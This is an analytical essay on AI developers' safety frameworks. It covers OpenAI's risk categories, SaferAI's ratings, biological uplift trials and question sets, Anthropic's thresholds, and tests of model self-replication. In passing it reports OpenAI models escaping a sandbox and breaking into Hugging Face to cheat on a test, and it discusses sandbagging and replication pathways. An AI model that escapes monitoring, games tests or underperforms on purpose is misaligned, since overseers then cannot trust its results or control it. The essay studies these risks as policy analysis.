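The explanation fits radiological weapons poorly. A dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, needs neither fissile material nor a secret design. Such a bomb might well fall short of the severity line, but OpenAI doesn't make that argument. It says only that its nuclear work informs its work on the "related but distinct" radiological risks.

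Google's first tests of Gemini did cover nuclear and radiological topics, with experts grading the model's answers to adversarial questions. OpenAI could reasonably reply that such questions show what a model knows and reveal little about whether anyone could build a weapon with its help. But OpenAI accepts indirect measurement for chemical weapons, which are on its tracked list. It gives priority to biological tests and uses their results as the indicator for both biological and chemical risk. Those tests could miss the chemical risk from a model that is much better at chemistry than at biology.

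A risk's presence on the tracked list is also weak evidence that the tests for it are good. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical essay on the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI hardly describes its evaluations in the framework, so readers have to look for details in the system cards of individual models.

### Whether an untestable threshold can bind anyone

OpenAI's decision on nuclear weapons has a good defense. If the company promised to stop work on any model that could meaningfully help build a nuclear weapon, but had no way to find out whether a model could, nobody could show that it had broken the promise. The promise would therefore not constrain it. A framework full of such promises might also make the enforceable ones easier to ignore.

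For the risks on its research list, OpenAI commits to developing threat models, investing in tests, and publishing summaries where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, receives the results of periodic reviews and can recommend changes. For nuclear and radiological capabilities, OpenAI may heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government. Meanwhile, it trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about nuclear weapons and tests whether they do.

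This defense would be stronger if risks on the research list eventually got tests and thresholds. In May 2026, 13 months after the reclassification, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how the company meets its legal duties. In the passage on nuclear weapons, OpenAI gives the same reasons in almost the same words and again promises more research on threat models.

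Without a precise threshold, a company can still act as if a model had crossed the line whenever it can't rule that out. OpenAI writes in the same document that it has done this with some models "out of an abundance of caution". One of its proposed responses to sandbagging is to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. With nuclear weapons, OpenAI might never be able to rule the ability out, in which case the safeguards would be permanent. That might add little burden, since OpenAI already trains its models to refuse to help with nuclear weapons, and any model at the High threshold for biology already needs tight security. The burden would be much greater for an ability like long-range autonomy, where the safeguards could interfere with ordinary work.

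### Unknown unknowns

The 2023 framework included a process for finding risks that nobody had yet identified. OpenAI wrote that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and described its four categories as a minimal set of tripwires for the catastrophes it could reasonably envision, so it promised a continual search for "unknown unknowns". The Preparedness team, which ran the evaluations, had to follow new research, monitor how people misused the models, report every month, and argue for new categories when it found a reason to. The team's case, with the evidence for and against, went to the Safety Advisory Group and then to the company's leadership, whom the board could overrule.

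The 2025 version has no such process and no longer gives any team the specific job of looking for new kinds of risk. Its change log, which lists 12 key changes, doesn't mention the process's removal. OpenAI says instead that it reviews the tracked categories periodically or when it learns something significant, and the whole framework at least once a year.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had "downgraded and excluded" key risk areas and warned readers not to rely on the change log. He argued that the whole point of the old approach was to treat unknown unknowns as a threat without having to identify them first. The five criteria make this impossible, because an unidentified risk has no identified pathway and no test, and so fails at least two of them.

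However, the old process was weaker than this objection may suggest. Unknown unknowns never had a threshold, so they could not have stopped a release. OpenAI also continued to identify new risks. For example, sandbagging has its own entry in the 2025 version but does not appear in the 2023 one.

OpenAI had already written down a risk close to the Hugging Face break-in, so it did not need a search for unknown unknowns to find it. The 2025 entry on hacking warns that an autonomous model able to get past sandboxing (the isolation of a test environment) or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. As Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

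OpenAI has said it will revise the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it is doing so because models are now approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, which the company had only imagined when it wrote most of the document in 2023. It is less clear who will look for unlisted risks. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

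### What other companies and governments test

Most developers' lists overlap heavily with OpenAI's. The governments' lists are harder to compare because the American one is largely secret and the British institute publishes results rather than thresholds.

| List | What it covers | What has no firm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | OpenAI called most of its thresholds speculative |
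| OpenAI, 2025 | Hacking; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement | Nuclear and radiological weapons; four kinds of autonomous or evasive behavior |
| OpenAI, 2026, for the EU Code of Practice and California's frontier AI law | Hacking; all four kinds of weapon; manipulation; loss of control | Manipulation; nuclear and radiological weapons; most of loss of control |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Hacking; all four kinds of weapon; manipulation; AI research | Misalignment |
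| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | All four kinds of weapon; AI research | Hacking |
| UK AI Security Institute | Published tests include biology, hacking and long software tasks | It does not decide on releases |
| US government | Hacking | The standard is classified |

An organization's mandate partly explains which risks it lists for testing. The director of the National Security Agency sets the American standard, which concerns hacking, the agency's specialty. The UK institute has no authority over model releases, so it can study an ability without saying what score would be too high.

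Expertise also affects which risks get tested. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it had grouped its risks partly so that specialists could build the tests for each group, and partly for "operational efficiencies". These are sensible ways to organize a team, but they are unrelated to how dangerous a risk is. Testing models for nuclear risks requires people with security clearances, which gives governments an advantage over companies.

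Companies also borrow from one another. OpenAI took some of its criteria from Meta and modeled some of its reporting on Anthropic's. The similarity of the companies' lists is therefore weak evidence that each company looked at the whole range of dangers and independently reached the same conclusion.

Law has had a more visible effect. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. In the European Union, a company can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the Code of Practice, which also requires a framework. To meet both sets of rules, OpenAI's 2026 document covers manipulation, nuclear weapons and loss of control, none of which appears in that form on OpenAI's own list of tracked risks. It also sets a much lower severity threshold, which includes any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion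 in damage, such as the chemical attack that killed 200 people.

But the longer legal list led to few new tests. OpenAI's document divides hacking, weapons and loss of control into three tiers of increasing risk. The upper two weapons tiers mention only biological and chemical threats. Manipulation has no tiers, and OpenAI calls its approach to it exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The loss-of-control tiers are also exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

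The law could even shorten companies' lists, because a company that risks a fine for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less beyond the legal minimum.

### Who checks the threat models

In December 2025, the research group SaferAI assessed 12 AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, which it adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The overall scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* range from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. OpenAI scored highest on identifying risks, but received only 32 percent.

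Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10 percent for explaining why they had left risks out. SaferAI criticizes OpenAI and Meta for publishing criteria without showing how the excluded risks fail them. This seems a little harsh in the case of nuclear weapons, where OpenAI gives a paragraph of reasons. Cohere also gave a reason for rejecting nuclear, radiological and autonomy risks, which was that the research on them was immature and often lacked clear threat models. OpenAI makes the same argument about measurability, but Cohere has no research list for the risks it leaves out.

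No company scored above 10 percent on searching for new kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 suggested that red-teaming might find some, and Nvidia said it might test for "emerging risks", but none described a process for finding them. Mowshowitz's complaint about OpenAI therefore applies to the other companies too.

Outside checks on threat models were almost as rare. SaferAI singled out only one commitment, from Anthropic, which expected its security audits to include "independent validation of threat modeling". That commitment concerned the security of the model itself, including how someone might steal it. For weapons and AI research, Anthropic committed only to making a "compelling case" that it had mapped the most likely and consequential threats.

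Most companies also published too little for outsiders to check their threat models independently. Meta described scenarios such as a fully automated attack on a well-defended corporate network. xAI set out five steps by which someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, and SaferAI called this the only published risk model in any of the frameworks. No company gave a probability or a severity score for its scenarios. Ten of the 12 companies also scored 10 percent or less on monitoring changes in the outside world, such as more capable attackers, so a threat model could go out of date without anyone noticing.

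These scores measure what companies promise in one kind of document, and a company may do more than it writes down. SaferAI scored whether a commitment was present, without judging how good it was. It had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, so its scores describe an old version. OpenAI draws on outside experts when it develops threat models, but its Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, and the company's leadership appoints the group's members.

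Outsiders have since gained more access to OpenAI. In November 2026 the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company as assessors, evaluating alignment, safeguards and monitoring. An assessor could find that a safeguard against biological weapons works well without asking whether OpenAI had planned for the right attacker.

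## Biological weapons: who is helped, and with what

Choosing which attacker to plan for is especially hard with biological weapons, because "bio uplift" can mean several kinds of help. A chatbot might teach a student what virologists already know, or save a virologist a month of reading. A specialized program might design a protein that nobody has made before.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain that runs from a harmful intention to an idea, to biological data such as a genome, to a living agent, and finally to the agent's release. AI might help at any stage, but help with one stage is of little use to someone who can't complete the next.

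### What "bio uplift" leaves open

Novices and experts need different things from a model. A novice may not know what to ask or how to spot a wrong answer. An expert can do both, but already knows much of what a chatbot could explain. There are also far fewer experts. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and materials to make and release a harmful agent.

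The type of weapon matters too. An attacker can follow published work to copy a known virus, but has to do research to make a new agent, because nobody has published instructions for it.

An attacker may lack knowledge, hands-on skill, materials or equipment. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people can't easily put into words. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) distinguishes physical skill, which people learn by doing, from other kinds of tacit knowledge. A written test can cover some of the other kinds, such as knowing why an experiment probably failed, but it can't test physical skill such as having steady hands.

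Most evaluations deal with chatbots. Biological design tools, models trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences, may pose a different danger. Ho and Berg suggest that chatbots mainly give more people abilities that some already have, while design tools could make the worst attacks worse. Peppin and colleagues argue, however, that the tools take so much expertise to use that the risk is mostly limited to states and other sophisticated users.

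Finally, a model's help has to be measured against a baseline. In 2023, Soice and colleagues had three small groups of students without scientific training use chatbots to plan a biological attack, and concluded that the models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible. As Peppin and colleagues point out, the study had no comparison group, so it couldn't show how far the students would have got with a search engine. Later studies gave a control group the internet. Unless the researchers block AI-written search results, that gives the group more help than the 2021 tools that OpenAI's thresholds use as a baseline. Using a control group with no internet would show how much a model can teach in total, which would matter mainly if the dangerous material disappeared from the web.

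| If the threat model assumes | The test that follows is |
|---|---|
| A novice | A trial with people who have little laboratory experience |
| An expert | A trial with trained biologists, or a comparison of the model with leading specialists |
| A known agent | Tasks that repeat published work with a harmless stand-in |
| A novel agent | Design problems with unpublished data, which the model can't have memorized |
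| Missing knowledge | Question sets and written plans |
| Missing hands-on skill | A trial in a physical laboratory |
| Missing materials | A trial in which participants have to obtain them |
| A chatbot | A person and a chatbot working together |
| A design tool | A comparison of its predictions with laboratory measurements |
| An attacker with internet access | A control group that has the internet |
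| An attacker without internet access | A control group that has neither the internet nor AI |

### Question sets

Question sets are the most common form of biological evaluation. In June 2025, Ho and Berg, who work with the research group Epoch AI, reviewed what eight developers had published. They found no sign that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any biological evaluations. Question sets that a computer can mark made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's.

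The three most widely used question sets differ a lot in how closely they relate to weapons. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy was designed to help models "unlearn" hazardous facts, and Ho and Berg thought its questions often resembled a science quiz. In part of another set, LAB-Bench, a model must find errors that were deliberately added to published laboratory instructions, but a real attacker could just look up the correct version.

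The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, covers knowledge closer to what an attacker would need. Its questions are about fixing problems in difficult virology experiments, often include images, and are meant to have answers that nobody could find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. Anthropic now uses that average as its threshold for notable ability. Its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reported scores of 47 percent for that model and 57.4 percent for the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

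By the time of Ho and Berg's review, the other two sets were largely saturated: models scored so high that their scores no longer distinguished them. Ho and Berg considered a poor score good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score "highly ambiguous", because no question set captures the difficulties of real work. These sets were therefore most useful for ruling out danger, which they could no longer do once models scored well.

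### A threshold of 125 percent

Developers also run evaluations that are closer to real use, but Ho and Berg found most of the descriptions too brief to interpret. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25 percent. Anthropic's threshold for "significant additional risk" was five times that score, or 125 percent.

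If the scale stopped at 100 percent, no model could have reached the threshold, because even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high as the control group's. Ho and Berg point out that the threshold makes sense if scores could go above 100 percent, but Anthropic didn't publish the range. It would also make sense if Anthropic had meant the odds of success, because the odds at 25 percent are one to three, and five times those odds corresponds to 62.5 percent.

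A threshold set as a ratio also depends heavily on how hard the task is. If the internet group had scored 5 percent, a model that raised the score to 25 percent would have reached the threshold, even though most of the plan would still have been wrong or missing. It may be right to keep the marking scheme of a weapons test secret, but Ho and Berg doubt that publishing the range of scores would have helped anyone build a weapon.

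Anthropic was unsure what the result meant. It wrote that it didn't know how uplift in an evaluation translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model.

### Why Anthropic raised its safeguards in May 2025

Anthropic still had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4. Its policy had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Any model past the threshold needed stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3.

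In May 2025, Anthropic put these safeguards in place without concluding that the model had reached the threshold. It called the step precautionary and provisional, and explained that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

Doubt was enough because Anthropic's policy required a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company decided in October 2024 to require this instead of relying on tests specified in advance, which might miss new risks. Claude 3 Opus, an older model, had not reached even Anthropic's most conservative warning levels for biology. With Opus 4, the company could no longer make a clear case because, it said, the relevant knowledge and abilities had kept improving.

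Ho and Berg largely agreed with the decision, even though they didn't think the evaluations gave strong evidence that models could help amateurs make biological weapons. These views are compatible because the evaluations could not settle whether the danger was real, and safeguarding a harmless model is a much smaller mistake than releasing a dangerous one without safeguards.

Anthropic's assumptions about attackers also affected which safeguards it chose. It expected harm to come from large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards on almost any request) than from theft. In the same month, Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, because the few employees who might be able to steal a model added little to this risk. A company that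 mainly feared a single expert team with a stolen model would have had reason to keep the requirement.

### Trials with people

Trials with human participants test more directly whether a model helps. RAND, an American research organization, and OpenAI each published one in 2024, and Peppin and colleagues summarize both. The UK AI Security Institute published its trial of protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for laboratory work, in December 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial in a physical laboratory. All four trials compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet.

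| Trial | Participants | Models | Task | Difference made by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 45 people with varied expertise | Not named | Plan a biological attack | Not significant |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 undergraduates | GPT-4 | Gather information for creating a biological threat | Not significant |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | Non-experts | Leading models of the time | Write a protocol for recovering a virus | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol |
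| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Leading models of mid-2025 | Carry out laboratory tasks | Not significant on the core tasks |

The first two studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are long out of date. Both were also small, and because the RAND participants worked in teams, there were fewer plans to compare than people, so only a large difference would have been detectable. A result that isn't statistically significant shows only that chance could explain the difference, so a headline reporting "no uplift" can mislead.

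The British result is strong evidence that AI helps people write feasible protocols. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But an odds ratio of 4.7 means that the success rate rose by a factor of less than 4.7, and how much less depends on the internet group's rate. If 10 percent of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 34 percent of the AI group would have done so, and if the internet group had managed 50 percent, the AI group would have reached 82 percent. The institute's report doesn't give either group's success rate.

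The institute rates the feasibility of protocols written by AI models on a 10-point scale, where a score below five means the protocol lacks at least one essential component. It had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to check the scale, which makes the score more trustworthy as a judgment of the written protocol.

### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices with the practical work. Between June and August 2025, their participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone on five tasks modeled on building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The researchers gave them goals and a well-stocked laboratory, but no instructions.

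The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI answers in their search results. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). These results are not entirely reassuring, because a few beginners without AI completed tasks that experts had expected to be hard, working half-days for eight weeks.

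Too few people finished to determine from the trial how much AI helps. The AI group was 0.79 times as likely to succeed as the internet group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This range includes a large reduction in the success rate, no effect, and more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

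Other measures mostly favored the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The gap was wider and significant among people who attended nearly every session, but excluding dropouts makes the two groups less comparable. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

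Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. Its best estimate was that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because they chose this analysis after seeing the results, it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance. It still suggests that the AI models of mid-2025 gave novices modest help at most.

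### Why the results differ

The British and American results are compatible because one trial tested protocol writing and the other tested laboratory work. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing the core laboratory tasks by 4.7, as it did for writing a protocol, about 25 percent of the AI group would have finished them. That is nearly four times the internet group's rate and well outside the confidence interval, so an advantage of that size does not seem to have carried over to laboratory work. The trials also used different models and participants, which may explain part of the gap.

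The participants' accounts suggest that hands-on skill was an obstacle. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, the AI users came to think AI had helped them less, while the people without it became more confident that it would have helped.

Missing knowledge was also a problem, and the models sometimes made it worse. In the DNA assembly task, they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. AI users first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but their requests were right about equally often. An expert might have caught the models' errors. Hong and colleagues make a similar point about question sets like the Virology Capabilities Test, which specialists write in technical language. A high score may therefore indicate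 how useful a model is to someone who could have asked the question, and overstate how useful it is to a beginner.

Some participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though the models could interpret photographs of experiments. The UK AI Security Institute reports that, in its own unpublished laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link on the cell task, the only one with enough successes to check. Such a link is weak evidence that the model caused the success, because a keen participant may both ask more questions and work harder.

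The trial could underestimate the danger, because real attackers might have more than eight weeks, stronger motivation and better models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial could also overestimate the danger, because participants had a working laboratory and a stockroom, and never had to join the separate tasks into one project.

A harder test would make participants find their own materials, set up their own workspace and carry out the whole process with a harmless virus. The designers would have to agree in advance on what result would justify costly safeguards, since otherwise either side could explain away a result it disliked. If most participants succeeded with or without AI, biological weapons would be a more urgent problem than people had thought, but restricting AI models would do little to solve it.

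### The skeptics' case and SecureBio's reply

Peppin and colleagues argued in 2024 that concern about AI and biological weapons exceeded the evidence for it. In their view, a claim that a model increases the risk needs both a sound threat model and a reliable way to test it, and the published work had neither. The studies that compared chatbots with the internet had not found a significant increase in risk. Even if they had, finding information is an early step toward an attack, and no study had measured how help at that step changes the chance of success.

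Peppin and colleagues were also doubtful about design tools. Programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, still made mistakes that limited their use in drug development, and the data needed to improve such tools were scarce and expensive. The researchers knew of no case of anyone using one to cause harm. They wanted evaluators to study the whole chain, and to pay more attention to models built for biology and less to general chatbots.

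Peppin and coauthors' demand for better threat models has held up well. Their summary of the evidence was weaker, because it relied on small studies that could easily have missed a real effect. Three of the four studies in their review also involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, so they were not fully independent. Peppin and several coauthors worked for AI model developers, though others came from universities and a research institute. Their paper described the danger as a future risk that needed continual reassessment.

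OpenAI's 2024 evaluation of its o1 models, which Peppin and colleagues discuss, shows how much a risk rating could depend on an assumption about what limits someone trying to make a biological weapon. OpenAI found that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but still rated the early versions of the model a limited risk, partly because they couldn't replace the hands-on skills that non-experts lack. That rating was reasonable if physical skill was the bottleneck. Ho and Berg think skeptics may exaggerate the importance of physical skill, since virologists don't seem to rank it far above the other obstacles, and some tacit knowledge isn't physical.

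SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* responds to the broader complaint that computer-based tests don't measure what stops attackers. It ranks these tests as weaker evidence than large laboratory trials but stronger than purely theoretical arguments. Only real incidents would be more conclusive than laboratory trials, though investigators might still struggle to show that an attacker would have failed without AI.

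The case for the middle of this hierarchy is mostly practical. A question set costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, and much less to run on each new model. A laboratory trial with enough participants costs millions, and SecureBio expects researchers to manage perhaps one such trial a year. By the time a trial's results appear, developers have released better models, so anyone who waits for laboratory evidence before acting will always be judging outdated models.

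SecureBio also defends using tests to rule out danger. If a model clearly lacks some knowledge even after a serious attempt to elicit it, the model is less likely to help with an attack that depends on that knowledge. A developer can't rule out much with a virology exam if its model already outscores virologists, but it can still use a harder test or compare one model with the next.

The most promising part of SecureBio's reply is a proposal to connect the two kinds of evidence. Researchers would use the records of a laboratory trial to identify where the AI's advice helped people out of difficulty or misled them, then check whether a computer-based test predicts those moments. SecureBio calls such tests "correlates of uplift", by analogy with the immune measurements that vaccine researchers use to predict protection. Researchers could then use one good trial to interpret the results of many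 cheap tests.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is a difficult place to start because it recorded only nine successes on the core tasks, far too few to show which test scores predict completion. Even so, SecureBio considers it the only uplift study so far that was large enough. The trial's records of intermediate steps might be more useful. SecureBio has a conflict of interest because it makes evaluations of the kind it is defending, but it lists their faults at length, including the risk that companies will train models to do badly on them.

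SecureBio guesses that the first people to carry out an AI-assisted attack would be those who could almost have managed it alone. If so, a trial could correctly find that AI gives novices little help, yet miss its effect on the people most likely to succeed. None of the four trials tested experts in a laboratory.

### Anthropic's thresholds for known and novel weapons

Anthropic separates the two kinds of attacker more clearly than most developers. Its lower threshold, CB-1, covers known chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it by significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to cause catastrophic damage. The upper threshold, CB-2, covers novel weapons and much better-equipped attackers. In March 2025, Anthropic had already added a threshold for help to moderately resourced state programs (Anthropic, 2026).

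The two thresholds require different tests. For known weapons, Anthropic uses the Virology Capabilities Test, longer virology tasks, and a test of whether a model could get around the checks that companies run on DNA orders. For novel weapons, in one test the model receives a small set of measurements and must predict how well other genetic sequences will work and design better ones. The sequences are unpublished, and 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning and biology have done the same task. Claude Opus 4.8 scored above the 90th percentile of these people on prediction but below the 75th on design. Anthropic regards the skill tested as necessary but not sufficient for designing novel sequences.

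On May 26, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the upper threshold.

| Part of the threat model | Earlier version | Version of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs |
| What the model contributes | Significant help | It replaces one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, from design to deployment |
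| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Baseline | None in the definition | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The policy's change log calls this a revision "to better track the threat model of concern". In the system card for Opus 4.8, released two days later, Anthropic called it a clarification. It argued that its earlier reasons for thinking models fell below the old threshold would also show they fell below the new one. The same argument would hold for any change that made the threshold harder to reach, so it is poor evidence that the meaning stayed the same.

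*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the rewrite raised the threshold, so a model that falls short of the new one may still have reached the old one. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the new wording treats a shortage of elite expertise as the only bottleneck that matters. A model that helped a team in another way, such as by making ordinary work much faster, might never reach the threshold even if it greatly raised the chance of an attack.

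Mowshowitz also calls the new threshold strictly harder to pass, which isn't quite right. The old definition required harm far beyond COVID-19, while the new one includes harm on the same scale. A model that could replace a leading specialist in designing a weapon that harmful would reach the new threshold but not the old one. For most models, though, the change in what the AI must contribute probably matters more, because making experts unnecessary is very different from helping a team that already has them.

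Anthropic ran only automated biological tests on Opus 4.8. It reasoned that trials with people were unnecessary because the model was no more capable overall than Mythos Preview, which it had judged to be below the upper threshold. The essay on construct validity notes that Opus 4.8 did better on two of the biological evaluations, including the prediction half of the sequence task. Its lead on the prediction half was small, 0.786 against 0.768, and Mythos Preview was ahead on most of the other measures. A more serious problem is that Anthropic applied its judgment about Mythos Preview to Opus 4.8 just as it changed the definition behind that judgment.

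In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5, had reached the threshold for known weapons but not for novel weapons. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Such help was close to what the old definition required, but whether Mythos 5 would have met that definition depends on the scale of the weapons it could help with.

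Anthropic reached the same pair of conclusions about Claude Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, pointed out that this judgment depended heavily on evaluations that need human experts. MCNAIR knew of no automated test for novel weapons that Anthropic had introduced since the sequence task. Human evaluations suit a threshold about replacing specialists better than automated tests do, but they are slow, and few people are qualified to take part.

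Besides relying on the upper threshold, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use, with almost all biology queries blocked, as *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains. The company cited an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programs, and noted that a sophisticated attacker can make a dangerous request look like ordinary research. A filter that lets through harmless-looking questions may be enough against a novice who doesn't know how to disguise a request, but Anthropic chose to turn away ordinary biologists as well to guard against state laboratories.

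## Autonomy: escape, automated research and misaligned agents

In the biological threat models, a person causes the harm and a model helps. Evaluators use "autonomy" when the model does much of the work itself, but the term has covered at least three threat models. A model might survive and copy itself outside its developer's control. It might speed up AI research until new dangers appeared faster than people could deal with them. Or a misaligned model might do harm from inside the company that built it.

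A model can pose one of these dangers without the others. A model that writes excellent research code may have no tendency to escape, and a misaligned model that works on its developer's computers could sabotage them without copying itself elsewhere.

### Models that copy themselves

In the assumed pathway, a model gets hold of its own weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it. It then moves them to computers its developer doesn't control, pays for those computers, and keeps running when people try to shut it down.

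ARC Evals built the first well-known tests of this pathway. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), its researchers connected GPT-4 and Claude to simple tools and gave the resulting agents 12 tasks, from easy ones such as finding a password in a set of files to harder ones such as setting up another language model on a rented server. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The researchers warned that this result did not rule out danger from the next generation of models, and that further training might make even the existing models much better at the tasks.

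Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who tested Gemini in 2024, called the danger self-proliferation. Their models also failed at most of the tasks, so they divided tasks into milestones and estimated how much help a model would need from a human expert to succeed, which let them tell near misses from hopeless attempts. They measured the help in bits, where one bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice.

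*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, splits the pathway into four stages: getting money and computing power, obtaining the weights, copying the model onto new computers, and staying there. It tests these with 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the groups, or in nine if only the hardest versions counted. Models could rent computers and copy weights out of systems with simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and keep their copies running. The paper concludes that models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own, but were improving rapidly.

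Allowing ten attempts is an assumption about the threat. A model that succeeds 7 percent of the time has a 52 percent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. Suppose it has to get through four stages, with a 7 percent chance of success on each attempt. If failure has no consequences and it can try each stage ten times, its chance of completing all four is about 7 percent. If the first failure alerts someone who shuts it down, its chance is about 1 in 42,000.

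Replication tests also can't show whether a model would try to escape, or how well it would do against a company's real security staff. They stop once the copies are running, so they don't cover how those copies would hurt anyone. A model may not need to copy itself to do damage. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used the break-in to cheat on a test, which is not a step on the replication pathway.

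### How OpenAI divided "model autonomy"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had a single category for model autonomy. In April 2025, the month *RepliBench* came out, OpenAI divided it into three. It kept AI self-improvement as a tracked risk with thresholds, and moved "autonomous replication and adaptation" and "long-range autonomy" to its research list. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction.

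OpenAI gave two reasons for treating self-improvement separately. It thought self-improvement posed a distinct risk, a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities", which was plausible and new and might cause harm that could not be undone. It also measured self-improvement with different tests. OpenAI said the threat models for replication and long-range autonomy were not yet mature enough for the scrutiny that tracked risks receive.

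Testers had been working on replication for two years by then, so a lack of tests can't have been the main obstacle. OpenAI's point about threat models is more convincing, because a great deal has to happen between a model copying itself and thousands of people dying. But the same is true of self-improvement, which OpenAI does track.

OpenAI also defines replication narrowly, as a model surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources and committing crimes that together cause severe harm, all without using an ability from any tracked category. A model that escaped by hacking would therefore count under hacking. This avoids counting the same danger twice, but it leaves nobody responsible for testing the whole sequence from escape to harm. OpenAI proposes to respond to replication by making it a tracked category, and only then would it need a threshold.

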